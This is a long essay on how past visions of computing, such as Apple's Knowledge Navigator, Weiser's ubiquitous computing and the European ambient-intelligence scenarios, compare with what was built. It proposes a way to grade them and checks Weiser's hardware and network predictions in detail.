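# How well did past visions of computing predict what was built?

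## What were the visions, and what did they say would be built?

Between the late 1980s and the late 2000s, computer companies, research laboratories and government advisers published detailed pictures of how people would use computers ten or twenty years later. Computing researchers usually call these pictures visions. They took the form of films, journal articles, television advertisements or sets of short stories, and were meant to guide research, persuade or sell. Visions seldom come with probabilities and often lack dates, so it is debatable whether they count as forecasts. But the years they described have mostly passed, so they can now be compared with what people use in 2026. The comparison could help test two suspicions: that the visions overestimated both how much machines would do by themselves and how much control users would have, and that they neglected who would pay.

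### Computers around 1990

In 1990 a computer was usually a box and a screen on a desk. Weiser (1991) wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* that more than 50 million personal computers had been sold, and complained that people could approach them only through jargon unrelated to their actual work. Nielsen (1993) listed the typical users in *Noncommand User Interfaces* as business professionals and hobbyists, and described portable computers as heavy. Few people had a mobile phone. The World Wide Web opened to the public only in 1991, and most home computers had no connection to any network. Gentner and Nielsen (1996) recalled in *The Anti-Mac Interface* that the original Apple Macintosh of 1984 had a small black-and-white screen and 128 kilobytes of memory. A phone with 8 gigabytes has about 65,000 times as much memory.

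Several of the visions start from the complaint that direct manipulation leaves too much work to the user. People operated the Macintosh, and soon most other machines, by acting on visible objects and getting an immediate, reversible result, as when they dragged a file's icon from one folder to another. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, traced the feeling of directness partly to the short distance between what a user intends and what the machine offers. Direct manipulation works well for a handful of files but becomes drudgery with hundreds, and Gentner and Nielsen compared the user to an assembly-line worker. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab made a similar objection in 1994, saying that the user has to start every task and monitor every event, and that untrained people could not work that way on the networks of the future (Elon/Pew Predictions Database).

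Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computers. According to *Being Human* (Harper, Rodden and colleagues, 2008), the field began in the late 1970s with the question of whether machines were easy to learn and use. One of its early tools, Fitts's law, predicts how long a person takes to hit a target of a given size with a mouse. Psychologists later added models of the mental steps in a task, and in one well-known case such a model showed that a proposed workstation for telephone operators would slow them down. Anthropologists, sociologists and designers joined the field in the 1990s. Fitts's law and the psychologists' models could predict in some detail how people would perform with an already specified interface, but not which interfaces people would have in twenty years.

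### Why anyone published a vision

The motives behind the visions were mostly practical. Apple's higher-education marketing group paid for the company's most famous concept film, and Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, first showed it in a speech at a conference on computing in universities. Research laboratories used visions to recruit colleagues to a programme of work.

In Europe, public money was at stake. ISTAG, an advisory group to the European Commission whose leaders included senior people from Philips and Finmeccanica, wanted to focus the continent's research on information technology. Burgelman, who took part in the work, recalled in *Slow Food, Slow Growth, Slow ICT* that policy makers needed a vision independent of the American one, which was mainly about infrastructure. *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research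 information service, describes how a British advice service for grant applicants used ISTAG's stories to advertise the programme to firms and laboratories that might bid for part of its 3.6 billion euros.

### Nine visions, 1987 to 2008

Apple's film Knowledge Navigator (1987) showed a machine that Sculley hoped to have early in the twenty-first century. A professor comes home and opens a tablet the size of a large book. An animated butler in a bow tie tells him who has called, finds research for his lecture on deforestation in the Amazon, and connects him to a colleague by video. The professor and his colleague build a simulation together during the call. The film took six weeks and cost $60,000 to make.

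Mark Weiser, who worked at Xerox's research centre PARC, proposed ubiquitous computing, in which many small networked computers would be spread through rooms and objects and people would use them without thinking about them. He compared this to the history of the electric motor. A factory in 1900 had one engine that drove everything through shafts and pulleys, while a car of Weiser's day had 22 motors that drivers didn't think about. PARC had already built prototypes in three sizes, called tabs, pads and boards (roughly the size of a sticky note, a sheet of paper and a blackboard), and Weiser wanted hundreds of them in each room. He expected ubiquitous computing to become the dominant way of using computers over the following twenty years, by about 2011.

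Calm computing, part of the same programme, aims to keep information at the edge of attention until it is needed. In 1991 Weiser's only term for this was a colleague's word, "periphery". He illustrated the idea with a woman called Sal, who keeps miniature copies of a co-worker's screens in a corner of her desk. She can't read them, but she notices out of the corner of her eye when they change, and feels more in touch with his work.

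Jakob Nielsen's 1993 paper surveyed prototypes and predicted that computers would watch users and infer what they wanted. Until then, users had controlled computers with precise commands, and even dragging an icon to the trash was a command. Nielsen had played a bat-and-ball video game fitted with an eye tracker. He looked at the ball, and the paddle moved where it was needed without his steering it. His table of computer generations had the new kind of interface starting in 1996, with a question mark for the end date. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, Nielsen (2026) pointed out that he had also called a full system unlikely within ten years in the 1993 paper.

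AT&T's "You Will" campaign, also from 1993, reached a much larger audience because it ran on television. The advertisements showed people speaking to a loved one through a wristwatch, getting driving directions from the dashboard and joining a meeting from the beach, but the slogan gave no date for these predictions. WIRED's *25 Years Ago, AT&T Predicted the Future We're Living Now* (2018) credits the ideas to scientists and engineers at Bell Labs, the company's research arm.

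Maes proposed software agents, programs that choose the steps for a task the user delegates. Her 1994 article, quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, compared an agent to a personal assistant that learns from its user and from other people's agents. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) describes two of her working examples, both narrow. Maxims tracked how a person handled e-mail and, once trained, suggested what to do with each new message. HOMR recommended music by finding other users with similar tastes. In a 1995 interview, also in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Maes guessed that her mail agent would be a product within two years.

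Starfire (1994) was Sun Microsystems' answer to Apple's film. Bruce Tognazzini led the project, drawing on more than a hundred engineers, designers, futurists and film-makers, and wanted something more realistic than the butler in Apple's film. Starfire is set in 2004 and shows an executive at a car maker preparing a presentation on a screen five feet wide, using voice, mouse and stylus. It also has an agent, which searches unprompted for later articles that link to the one she is looking for.

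Don Gentner and Nielsen, also at Sun, reversed every one of Apple's published design principles for the Macintosh to see what would follow. The resulting interface was built on language. The computer would know much more about each document, such as its topic, its importance and what it relates to, and would share control with an expert user. Gentner and Nielsen called themselves devoted fans of the Macintosh and presented the work as an exploration, but it was still contentious. In *The Anti-Mac*, Gentner and Nielsen (1995) had already argued the case against two Apple researchers in a staged debate at the field's main conference.

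*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) sets out ISTAG's vision of ambient intelligence, compiled with the help of 35 experts. Ambient intelligence is the European version of ubiquitous computing, in which surroundings recognise people and act on their behalf. The report illustrates it with four stories. In one, Maria walks through immigration at a Far Eastern airport without stopping because a device on her wrist handles the identity check, and her hotel room adjusts to her as she enters. In another, Carmen's fridge displays a recipe and highlights the milk and eggs she needs to buy. In a third, Dimitrios has a "Digital Me", a device in his clothes or body that answers his phone in a copy of his voice. When his wife calls, it keeps her talking until it classifies the call as urgent enough to disturb him.

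The last of the nine, *Being Human*, came out of a two-day meeting that Microsoft Research organised near Seville in March 2007. According to Kaye, Sellen and colleagues (2021) in *HCI 2020*, it had 45 authors. *Being Human* divides computing into eras by the number of machines per person, from one computer for many users in the 1960s to thousands of computers per user in 2020 and beyond. But Harper and colleagues mainly argued that, with machines everywhere, HCI research should put human values at its centre and ask why a technology should have a role at all.

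| Year | Vision | Sponsor | Purpose | Horizon | What people would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Knowledge Navigator | Apple | Marketing to universities | Early 21st century | A tablet with a talking assistant |
| 1991 | Ubiquitous computing (Weiser) | Xerox PARC | Research programme | About 2011 | Hundreds of small machines per room |
| 1993 | Noncommand interfaces (Nielsen) | Bellcore, a telephone research company | Survey and thesis for researchers | From 1996, full system after 2003 | Machines that infer what the user wants |
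| 1993 | "You Will" | AT&T | Advertising | None | Wrist phones, dashboard directions, remote meetings |
| 1994 | Software agents (Maes) | MIT Media Lab | Research programme | About 1997 for the mail agent | Programs that learn a user's habits |
| 1994 | Starfire | Sun Microsystems | Promotion, guidance for designers | 2004 | A desk-sized screen with an agent |
| 1996 | Anti-Mac (Gentner and Nielsen) | Sun Microsystems | Thought experiment | "Near future" | A language-based interface for experts |
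| 2001 | Ambient intelligence (Ducatel and colleagues) | European Commission | Focus for research funding | 2010 | Responsive surroundings and a digital double |
| 2008 | *Being Human* (Harper and colleagues) | Microsoft Research | New agenda for HCI | 2020 | Thousands of embedded computers per person |

### The visions contradicted each other

Weiser was writing partly against Apple when he called laptops, "dynabooks" (an earlier idea for a personal portable computer) and Apple's "knowledge navigators" only a transitional step. He argued that even the best portable machine keeps its owner's attention on a single box, and compared carrying one to owning just one very important book. He also wrote that "No revolution in artificial intelligence is needed" for the future he wanted. For example, his automatic diary would infer a meeting when badges showed several people in one room, and guess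 its subject from the files open on the wall display, without having to understand the conversation. Sal's alarm clock, which offers her coffee when she stirs, recognizes only the words "yes" and "no".

Apple and Maes made intelligent software central to their visions. The professor's butler has to understand speech, judge which callers matter and identify relevant research. *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article, pictured agents as "living" figures on the screen, with facial expressions in place of windows and text. The European scenarios then combined intelligent agents with Weiser's approach. Sleep (2001), in *Ambient Intelligence*, described the idea as essentially an elaboration of Weiser's, but the double that negotiates with Dimitrios's wife goes well beyond Weiser's clock, which recognises two words, and arguably beyond the butler.

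Some people in the field wanted neither. The introduction to Ben Shneiderman's *Beyond Intelligent Machines* (1993) complained that it was hard to go to a computer conference without seeing a video of a machine that talks from a wall or a desk. Shneiderman, who ran the University of Maryland's HCI laboratory, held that users want direct and immediate control over a computer, which differs from how they deal with people. Gentner and Nielsen replied, in effect, that having control also means having to exercise it, and that nobody wants to supervise a task as routine as making toast.

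Some disagreements were narrower. Nielsen thought virtual reality might be the ultimate noncommand interface, while Weiser called it the idea most opposed to his own, because it shuts out other people, weather and trees. Maes was designing for untrained users, but Gentner and Nielsen thought it reasonable for people to spend several years learning to communicate with computers. They also expected a machine capable of normal conversation to remain science fiction "for some time yet", nine years after Apple had depicted one in a film. Weiser said that a pad people have to carry around is a failure, whereas AT&T's advertisements and Maria's story both depend on a device that its owner takes everywhere.

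This makes a single verdict on all the visions rather meaningless. If most people ended up with one important machine that they took everywhere, that would count for Apple's vision and against Weiser's. The nine visions are also not independent. Knowledge Navigator prompted Starfire and annoyed Weiser, Weiser's article influenced the European scenarios, and Nielsen contributed to two of the papers. When several visions share a prediction that later came true, it may be one good guess repeated.

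### What fame does to the sample

These nine visions are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Apple alone made at least five more concept films in 1987 and 1988, including *High School 2000* and *Healthcare 2008*, and none is as well known as the one with the butler. The conference videos that *Beyond Intelligent Machines* complained about have mostly been forgotten too.

Judging past predictions by the visions that became famous could bias the record in either direction. Some visions may be remembered because they came true, which would make the record look better than it was. WIRED wrote in 2018 that people remember AT&T's "You Will" campaign for its accuracy, in an article that was partner content made with AT&T. A company has little reason to mark the anniversary of a campaign that got the future wrong. Research visions could make the record look worse, because bold ideas attract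 funding and citations but probably fail more often than modest ones. These visions became famous before anyone could know how they would turn out. ERCIM News reported that ambient intelligence was in the European work programme for 2000 and 2001, soon after ISTAG first proposed it.

Modest ideas make dull films, and few of the nine visions are modest. Shneiderman and people at Apple defended direct manipulation ably, yet none of the nine shows people in 2010 still pointing at icons. The hit rate for these nine is therefore weak evidence about visions in general. Comparisons within the set, such as whether claims about hardware did better than claims about assistants, are less affected, though a company may well remember its good gadgets and forget its bad ones.

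## Can a vision be scored as a forecast?

Some researchers who study these visions think scoring them is a mistake. *Envisioning Ubiquitous Computing* (Reeves, 2012) argues that visions usually mix fiction, extrapolation and forecast, and that readers run into problems when they treat the whole mixture as a forecast. Weiser's article contains all three. He extrapolated the trend in chip speeds, forecast which kind of computing would dominate, and invented a day in the life of a character called Sal.

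Reeves also thought that people rarely write visions to make accurate predictions. They write them to found a research area, justify their interest in a technology, inspire colleagues or attract funding, and they seldom say which. Reeves suspected that Weiser's intended audience included Xerox's managers. The article appeared in a popular science magazine that they might read, at a time when Xerox was turning from a photocopier maker into "The Document Company". When Weiser later wrote for computer scientists, he concentrated on technical problems and didn't elaborate on an imagined future. Reeves dates the new company name to 1994, three years after the article, so his claim about Xerox's managers is a plausible guess.

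Reeves compared ubiquitous computing with virtual reality, whose promoters made even larger claims. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, said that "in the long run, it's going to shut down television". By 2012 people were using immersive virtual reality for military training and for treating phobias, but television had not shut down. Reeves concluded that such visions were plainly wrong if read as forecasts, and that it is better to read them as fiction about the concerns of their own time. This doesn't quite follow, because Lanier's claim reflected the concerns of his time but was also about the future, and one can ask whether it came true. The main difficulty is that "in the long run" sets no deadline, so the claim can never be shown to have failed.

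### The future just around the corner

The anthropologist Genevieve Bell and the computer scientist Paul Dourish found the same problem throughout research on ubiquitous computing. In 2007 they pointed out that its researchers kept describing a future just around the corner, which they called the "proximate future". They judged that 47% of the 108 papers in the proceedings of the field's Ubicomp conference from 2001 to 2004 looked towards such a future. Almost a quarter of the papers at the conference from 2001 to 2005 cited Weiser's founding articles. Scientists normally cite older articles for results they are building on, but Bell and Dourish noticed that these researchers often cited Weiser for what was about to happen, more than ten years after he wrote.

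Bell and Dourish saw two ways to answer whether ubiquitous computing had arrived. It may never arrive, because researchers keep placing it in the future, or it may have arrived already in a form they did not recognise, such as the mobile phones and networks of Singapore and Korea. Bell and Dourish thought that both were true, and that the field was still trying to build the future as people had imagined it in 1989.

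The counts come from a single conference, and deciding whether a paper looks towards a proximate future takes some judgement. They also measure how researchers presented their work, not whether Weiser's predictions came true. In a later book, *Divining a Digital Future*, Dourish and Bell (2011) called the field's guiding ideas a mythology, but explained that they did not mean the ideas were false.

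### Why grade them anyway

Weiser, unlike Lanier, gave dates. He predicted that ubiquitous computing would become dominant within twenty years. He also gave figures for some of the hardware, writing, for example, that by the end of the 1990s a screen of 1000 by 800 pixels would weigh perhaps 100 grams. He was confident that cheap processors and displays would come easily, but he called the trends in software and networks "more problematic".

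Weiser was much less sure about Sal. He compared imagining her day to predicting *Finnegans Wake* just after the invention of writing on clay tablets, and he called the result a speculation. So he roughly drew Reeves's distinction between forecast and fiction himself. A grader can follow it by scoring the two separately and counting a miss in Sal's story less against him than a miss on the weight of a screen.

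Another reason to grade the visions is that people committed money and careers to them. *Futures in the making* (Kinsley, 2012) reports that EQUATOR, a British research collaboration on ubiquitous computing, received over £10 million between 2000 and 2006, and that the European Union's Disappearing Computer initiative distributed over €40 million between 2000 and 2004. A former HP Labs researcher told Kinsley that a vision can excite a funding agency or a company and keep the money flowing, but that "you can kind of get it wrong that way too". Gregory Abowd of Georgia Tech worked in the field for most of his career. In *What next, Ubicomp?* (2012), he replied to Bell and Dourish that the nearness of the future was what had made it so compelling, because Weiser's ideas looked both futuristic and attainable to early researchers.

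This doesn't prove that the funders believed every detail. Kinsley found that researchers didn't measure their progress against these futures, and a government might reasonably fund a vision for its expected by-products. But calling a vision "attainable" is a claim about what will happen, and Abowd and others chose their work partly because they believed it. Anyone deciding whether to work on a new vision would want to know how often such claims turn out to be right.

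### Splitting a prediction into four parts

Bell and Dourish could say both that ubiquitous computing never arrives and that it is already here because "it" covers several things. People can do much of what Weiser described, but not with the machines he described. The disagreement mostly goes away if a grader splits each claim into four parts:

- **Function** is what people can do. It counts as a hit if ordinary people now do it, outside laboratories and pilot projects. It counts as a partial hit if only some people can, or if users have to do part of the work that the vision gave to the machine.
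- **Form** is the device or mechanism they do it with.
- **Date** is when it should have happened. If a vision gives one date for the whole, its details inherit that date.
- **Provider** is who builds the thing and gets paid for it.

If a vision omits one of these, that part gets no grade. Otherwise an advertisement with no dates would score worse than a vague promise with a generous deadline. The omission is still worth recording, because one suspicion about the visions is that they left out who would pay.

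Function and form need separate grades mainly because the visions disagreed about form. AT&T's advertisements and Weiser both get credit for function when a phone gives driving directions, but Weiser thought that carrying one important machine was the wrong approach. Grading only function would give both visions the same credit and leave out this disagreement.

The grader also has to decide what the words mean before looking at the outcome. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) includes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Weiser's "dominant mode of computer access" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the number of machines, the hours people spend with them or the share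 of tasks they do on them, and these measures may give different answers. Anyone grading in 2026 already knows roughly how things turned out, so writing the rules down first only partly protects against hindsight.

### Why probability scores don't work here

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score. The forecaster gives each event a probability *p*. The outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

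The visions came without probabilities, so there is no *p* to put into the formula. A grader could treat every prediction as certain and set *p* to 1. Each hit would then score 0 and each miss 1, so the average would be the share of misses, which a simple count already gives. It would also be unfair to someone like Weiser, who said that parts of his article were speculative. Some researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but Muehlhauser wanted to see more validation before relying on that, and it would be hard to do with a film.

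Without stated probabilities, one can't tell from a hit rate alone whether the people who wrote the visions were overconfident. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the forecaster was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

A hit rate also depends on how easy the predictions were. Muehlhauser's example of an easy one is that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Comparing the hit rate with a baseline would correct for this. The baseline could be a poll of educated people from the same year or a straight line extending the existing trend. Hardware has trends to extend, but there is usually no baseline for talking butlers and sticky-note computers, so the grader has to judge how surprising the claim was at the time.

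### Who does the grading

People tend to judge their own predictions generously. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave his much better marks than outside graders did, and Nielsen's 2026 look back at his 1993 paper is also a self-assessment. Abowd was an outside reader of Weiser's article, but he wasn't neutral, because his field is based on it. He also said that judging the correctness of past predictions wasn't his purpose. He wrote that many of Weiser's predictions had come true, above all the spread of connected devices of different sizes. But he thought Weiser was clearly wrong to expect the smallest machines to be impersonal and disposable, since smartphones are neither.

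A strict grader who demands every detail will fail almost any story, because stories are full of details that nobody meant as predictions. It doesn't matter much whether Sal's alarm clock offers her coffee or tea. The four parts help a little, since someone who thinks a grade is too harsh or too lenient can see which part it came from.

Selective memory is harder to correct for. Muehlhauser noticed that people cite a few prescient forecasts if they think long-range forecasting works, and a few embarrassing ones if they think it doesn't. In a well-known case that Reeves discussed, admirers often credit Vannevar Bush, an American engineer and science administrator, with having forecast the web in his essay "As We May Think". But Tim Berners-Lee developed the web for the modest purpose of keeping track of the connections among people, computers and projects at the physics laboratory CERN. Once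 the web existed, people could look back and find the old essay that most resembled it, but they don't look for essays that resemble things that never existed.

The main protection against biased selection is to choose the claims before knowing how they scored, and preferably to grade every gradable claim in a document. This only partly works for famous visions, because some are famous for the predictions they got right.

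### When readers build the prediction

A vision can also come true because people read it. Moore's law is the best-known example in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate, and expected this to continue. Reeves, citing a historian of technology, pointed out that chip manufacturers then used projections of Moore's law as production targets. Kinsley called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, and added that Weiser's article took this kind of progress for granted. If so, Weiser's hardware predictions relied on a trend that the chip industry was working to maintain.

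Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, described the general mechanism by which promises become requirements. Someone promises that a technology will do something, others plan around it, and eventually engineers have to deliver it because it is in the plan. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that expectations matter most before there is a market, when investment has to continue even though nobody has yet shown that the technology is useful. Most of the visions date from this stage.

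Sometimes the people who build a technology first help depict it in fiction. The makers of the film *Minority Report* held a three-day conference about life in 2054 and took technical advice from members of MIT's Media Lab. One of the advisers, John Underkoffler, later built a gesture-controlled interface like the one in the film and demonstrated it publicly in 2010. PARC went further. Its researchers worked in an environment made of equipment that would be widely available only later, an approach they called using a "time machine". Weiser's article was partly a report on that work.

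A self-fulfilled prediction is still correct and should count as a hit. But it is weaker evidence that the author could see ahead, because his influence or budget may have mattered more. Misses are easier to interpret. If readers spent years and millions trying to build something and people still don't use it, the vision failed despite that effort. Reeves quotes a researcher who observed that badges for tracking people around an office never became standard equipment, probably not for technical reasons, although several laboratories had worked on them.

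### A worked example: Sal's foreview mirror

On her way to work, Sal checks the traffic in her car's "foreview mirror". Weiser never explained the device, but the name suggests a rear-view mirror that shows what lies ahead. Sal sees a slowdown and notices a food shop on a side street, "and a new one at that", so she takes the next exit and gets a coffee while avoiding the jam. When she arrives at work, the foreview helps her find a parking space quickly.

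In the passage, Weiser makes three claims about function, which are that a device in Sal's car would inform her about traffic, shops and parking. He also specifies its form, a mirror. He gives no date for Sal's day, so the deadline for these claims is the one he gave for ubiquitous computing as a whole, twenty years, which ended in September 2011. He does not say who would provide the information.

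Traffic information came early, when Japan launched VICS on 23 April 1996. The service sent information on jams around Tokyo to car navigation screens by radio and from roadside beacons. *Section4 ITS deployment progress in Japan*, a page from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes it as the world's first such service. BetaNews' *Google Adds Real-Time Traffic to Maps* (2007) reported that Google Maps showed traffic for more than 30 American cities, with congested roads in red. In July 2007, Tsui's *Real time traffic, now on your iGoogle page* recommended the mobile version of Google Maps to people who, like Sal, were already in the car and wanted to avoid the jam ahead.

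It is more doubtful whether the food shop counts as a correct prediction. By 2015 Google let drivers search for places along their route without leaving navigation, and recommended places to eat. But a driver who searches has to think of coffee first, while Sal notices the shop in the mirror without searching and can tell that it is new.

Parking is the oddest of the three. VICS already transmitted car park vacancies, according to Trends in Japan's *Traffic Information Relay System* (1996). In April 2011, five months before Weiser's deadline, San Francisco launched SFpark, which let people look up free spaces on an iPhone (City of San Francisco, *Mayor Lee Launches SFPARK Pilot*, 2011). The trial covered 7,000 of 28,800 metered spaces and most of the city's own garages, according to *SFpark Pilot Program* by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. The batteries in the street sensors then wore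 out. 7x7 reported that the city planned to turn the sensors off from 1 January 2014, which would end the live information on street spaces. Because SFpark was a pilot covering part of one city, a grader would have called the prediction a partial hit in 2012 and, for street spaces, a lapsed one two years later. Fortune (2015) described a BMW dashboard display whose coloured bars showed the probability of finding a space on the street. The display is useful, but it gives an estimate rather than a view of an empty space.

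As for form, drivers mostly get all this from a phone or a dashboard screen. Tempo's *Xiaomi Releases New Smart Rearview Mirror* describes a mirror with a screen and navigation, priced at 999 yuan in China, but it is a niche product. The prediction missed if "form" means a mirror, but VICS met it in 1996 if "form" means any built-in display that a driver can take in at a glance. Someone who settles the definition after reading about VICS will be tempted to choose the broader one.

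| What the grader requires | Traffic ahead | New food shop | Parking space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Hit | Partial, the driver has to ask | Partial, some places only or an estimate |
| Function by 2011 | Hit | Partial at best | Partial, Tokyo and a trial in San Francisco |
| Function in a mirror | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Function in any built-in display | Hit | Partial | Partial |
| Function from the right provider | No grade | No grade | No grade |

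The bottom row is empty because Weiser didn't say who would provide these services. A grader who counted that omission as a miss would fail the whole passage. The actual providers were quite different from each other. Manufacturers ran VICS with the backing of the police and two ministries, and drivers paid no fee. Federal money covered 80% of SFpark. Google collected traffic data from its users' phones and showed it to them on a map. *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) presented sharing this data as a small good deed by people stuck in a jam.

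Even the clearly correct prediction deserves somewhat less credit, because drivers already had traffic reports on the radio. Weiser was predicting that an existing service would become more detailed and easier to see. On the other hand, his article probably didn't cause the outcome. The Japanese system launched less than five years after the article appeared, and *First Phase of Vehicle Information and Communication System (VICS) Deployment* describes the launch as the result of long preparation by government agencies, academics and companies.

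## How accurate were Weiser's numbers for hardware and networks?

Weiser's hardware figures take fewer judgement calls to grade than Sal's mirror did, because they are measurable, such as a screen weight of 100 grams. He expected the display, the battery and the processor "by the end of the decade", which a generous grader can read as the end of 2000. He gave no date for storage, networks or wall displays, so his twenty-year deadline of September 2011 applies to them.

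| Claim | Deadline | Nearest product or standard at that date | First met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of 1,000 by 800 pixels, under a centimetre thick, about 100 grams | 2000 | Laptop panels of 1,024 by 768 pixels, several times too heavy | Pixels by 2000, weight about 2011 and only at phone size | Pixels hit, weight miss |
| Several days of continuous use from a small battery | 2000 | Laptops that ran for a few hours | 2009, on an e-reader | Miss |
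| A billion operations a second | 2000 | 1 GHz Pentium III and Athlon | 1999 or 2000 | Hit |
| 16 megabytes of memory on the same chip | 2000 | 256 kilobytes | 2006, on a server chip | Miss |
| Processor using a few percent of the display's power | 2000 | About 23 watts for the Pentium III alone | No clear date | Miss |
| 60 megabytes in a matchbook-sized store | 2011 (inherited) | Memory cards holding many gigabytes | 1999 or earlier | Hit, much too low |
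| Terabyte storage so common that nobody deletes files | 2011 (inherited) | One-terabyte desktop disks | Capacity about 2010 | Capacity hit, deleting partial |
| Low-power radio at 250,000 bits per second | 2011 (inherited) | IEEE 802.15.4 | 2003 | Hit |
| Gigabit wired networks become cheap | 2011 (inherited) | Gigabit ports in ordinary PCs | Mid-2000s | Hit |
| Wall display with tens of millions of pixels | 2011 (inherited) | Walls of tiled monitors in laboratories | 2015 as a single screen | Partial |

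### A billion operations a second

Weiser wrote that processors had reached a million instructions per second in 1986 and were doubling in speed every year. At that rate, they would pass a billion instructions per second in 1996 and reach about 16 billion in 2000, after fourteen doublings.

Yet he forecast only a billion. He mentioned that some people in the industry expected growth in raw speed to level off around 1994, and he seems to have allowed for this. Eight doublings give 256 million by 1994, and two more over the next six years give about a billion.

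Gigahertz chips arrived almost exactly when Weiser predicted. Intel (1999) demonstrated a gigahertz processor to developers in February 1999, and Intel (2000) put a 1 GHz Pentium III on sale on 8 March 2000, in limited quantities and at $990 each in orders of a thousand. Diefendorff (2000) reported in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair* that AMD had announced its 1 GHz Athlon two days earlier. A gigahertz is a billion clock cycles per second, not a billion instructions, but both chips could finish more than one instruction per cycle. On Dhrystone, an old benchmark that rates processors against a minicomputer from 1977, a 600 MHz Pentium III from 1999 scored about 2 billion instructions per second and a 1.2 GHz Athlon from 2000 scored about 3.6 billion. Weiser's forecast was therefore low by a factor of two to four, while the trend he quoted was high by a factor of more than four.

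The trend overestimated processor speeds because they didn't double every year. *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, from the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, used 60% a year as a rule of thumb, and Diefendorff gave about the same rate for clock speeds. Growth of 60% a year from Weiser's starting point gives 1.6¹⁴, or about 720 million instructions per second in 2000. Doubling every year over the same fourteen years gives a figure about 23 times as high.

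Even so, a billion was not an obvious guess. The engineer Kopp (2000) recalled that if anyone had suggested a gigahertz processor a decade earlier, "I would have laughed very hard indeed". The industry was then struggling to run processors above 50 MHz. Weiser did better than an engineer's intuition by extrapolating a trend and lowering the result.

### The chip was fast, but not in a tablet

However, Weiser wanted this processor to drive a 100-gram display rather than run a desktop computer. Most of the misses in the table come from combining that processor with such a light display.

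Weiser also expected the chip to hold 16 megabytes of memory, along with sound, video and network interfaces. The published article calls the memory "on-board", which could include a separate chip next to the processor, but Weiser's edited draft specifies "a single microprocessor chip". By the draft's standard, he was far off. According to Tom's Hardware, the first gigahertz Athlon had 512 kilobytes of second-level cache, located outside the processor. AMD planned to move 256 kilobytes onto the chip later in the year, a sixty-fourth of what Weiser expected. If a separate memory chip counts, his prediction was met, since a typical one held about 32 megabytes by 2002.

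That last figure comes from *Disappearing Hardware* (Want, Pering, Borriello and colleagues, 2002), a review of Weiser's hardware ten years on. Roy Want had designed the tab at PARC, so he knew the original aims well but also had a stake in them. According to the review, processors in handheld organisers already combined memory and screen controllers with other interfaces on one chip. So the integration Weiser described existed, but in chips much slower than a gigahertz.

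Power was the biggest problem. Weiser thought the processor would draw a few percent of the power the display needed, and that a small battery would last several days. Want and colleagues describe the Itsy, an experimental pocket computer with a 2.2 watt-hour battery. A device running for three days on that battery could use an average of 0.03 watts, which would leave about a thousandth of a watt for Weiser's processor. Diefendorff put the 1 GHz Pentium III at about 23 watts, enough to drain the Itsy's battery in under six minutes, and the Athlon at almost 60. Phones with gigahertz processors went on sale around 2009, about nine years later than Weiser predicted.

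Weiser's prediction for the display was more accurate on pixels than on weight. In 1991 the common flat panel was black and white, with 640 by 480 pixels. In 2002 most new laptops had a 13-inch colour screen with 1,024 by 768 pixels, only 2% fewer than the 800,000 Weiser predicted. But a 13-inch panel weighed several hundred grams, and its backlight used about a third of the laptop's power. Weiser never said how large his screen would be. Samsung's first Galaxy Note, a phone from late 2011, had 1,280 by 800 pixels and weighed 178 grams including the battery, so its screen alone probably met his prediction for weight. But Weiser was thinking of the pad, which was about the size of a sheet of paper.

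### Why batteries fell behind

Paradiso and Starner (2005) compared laptop components over time and found that battery energy had improved the most slowly. By the early 2000s, disks held more than 1,200 times as much data as in 1990, but batteries stored only about three times as much energy per kilogram. *Human Generated Power for Mobile Electronics* (2004) reports that memory grew 256-fold between 1990 and 2003.

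Want and colleagues cited a projection that battery capacity would grow roughly 10% a year for the next few years. A laptop that runs for three hours needs 24 times as much energy to run for three days, which would take 33 years at that rate. With better batteries alone, Weiser's claim would not have come true until the 2030s.

Manufacturers eventually achieved several days of battery life with a different kind of screen, electronic ink. Amazon's Kindle DX of 2009 had 1,200 by 824 pixels, was less than a centimetre thick and ran for days on a charge. Electronic ink uses power mainly when the picture changes, so keeping a page of text on screen takes almost none. But it refreshes slowly and, in 2009, showed only shades of grey. In 2026, devices with colour screens still can't run continuously for several days on a charge.

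### Storage and wall displays

Weiser was right to call 60 megabytes in a matchbook a "conservative extrapolation". IBM's Microdrive, a hard disk about an inch square, held up to 340 megabytes when it went on sale in 1999 and, according to Want and colleagues, one gigabyte by 2002.

Terabyte disks took longer. Hitachi began selling one for desktop computers in 2007, and they were ordinary by 2011. Weiser thought that so much space would make deleting files "virtually unnecessary", because a terabyte could hold roughly the contents of the Library of Congress. This came true for documents, but he didn't account for video. A terabyte holds only about 44 hours of video at 50 million bits per second, and many people still delete videos to make room on their phones.

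Weiser reasoned that a wall display has to be as sharp as a desk monitor, about 80 pixels per inch, because people write on a whiteboard at arm's length as well as read it from across the room. PARC's own boards measured about 40 by 60 inches, so they needed about 15 million pixels to reach that sharpness, but they had fewer than 800,000.

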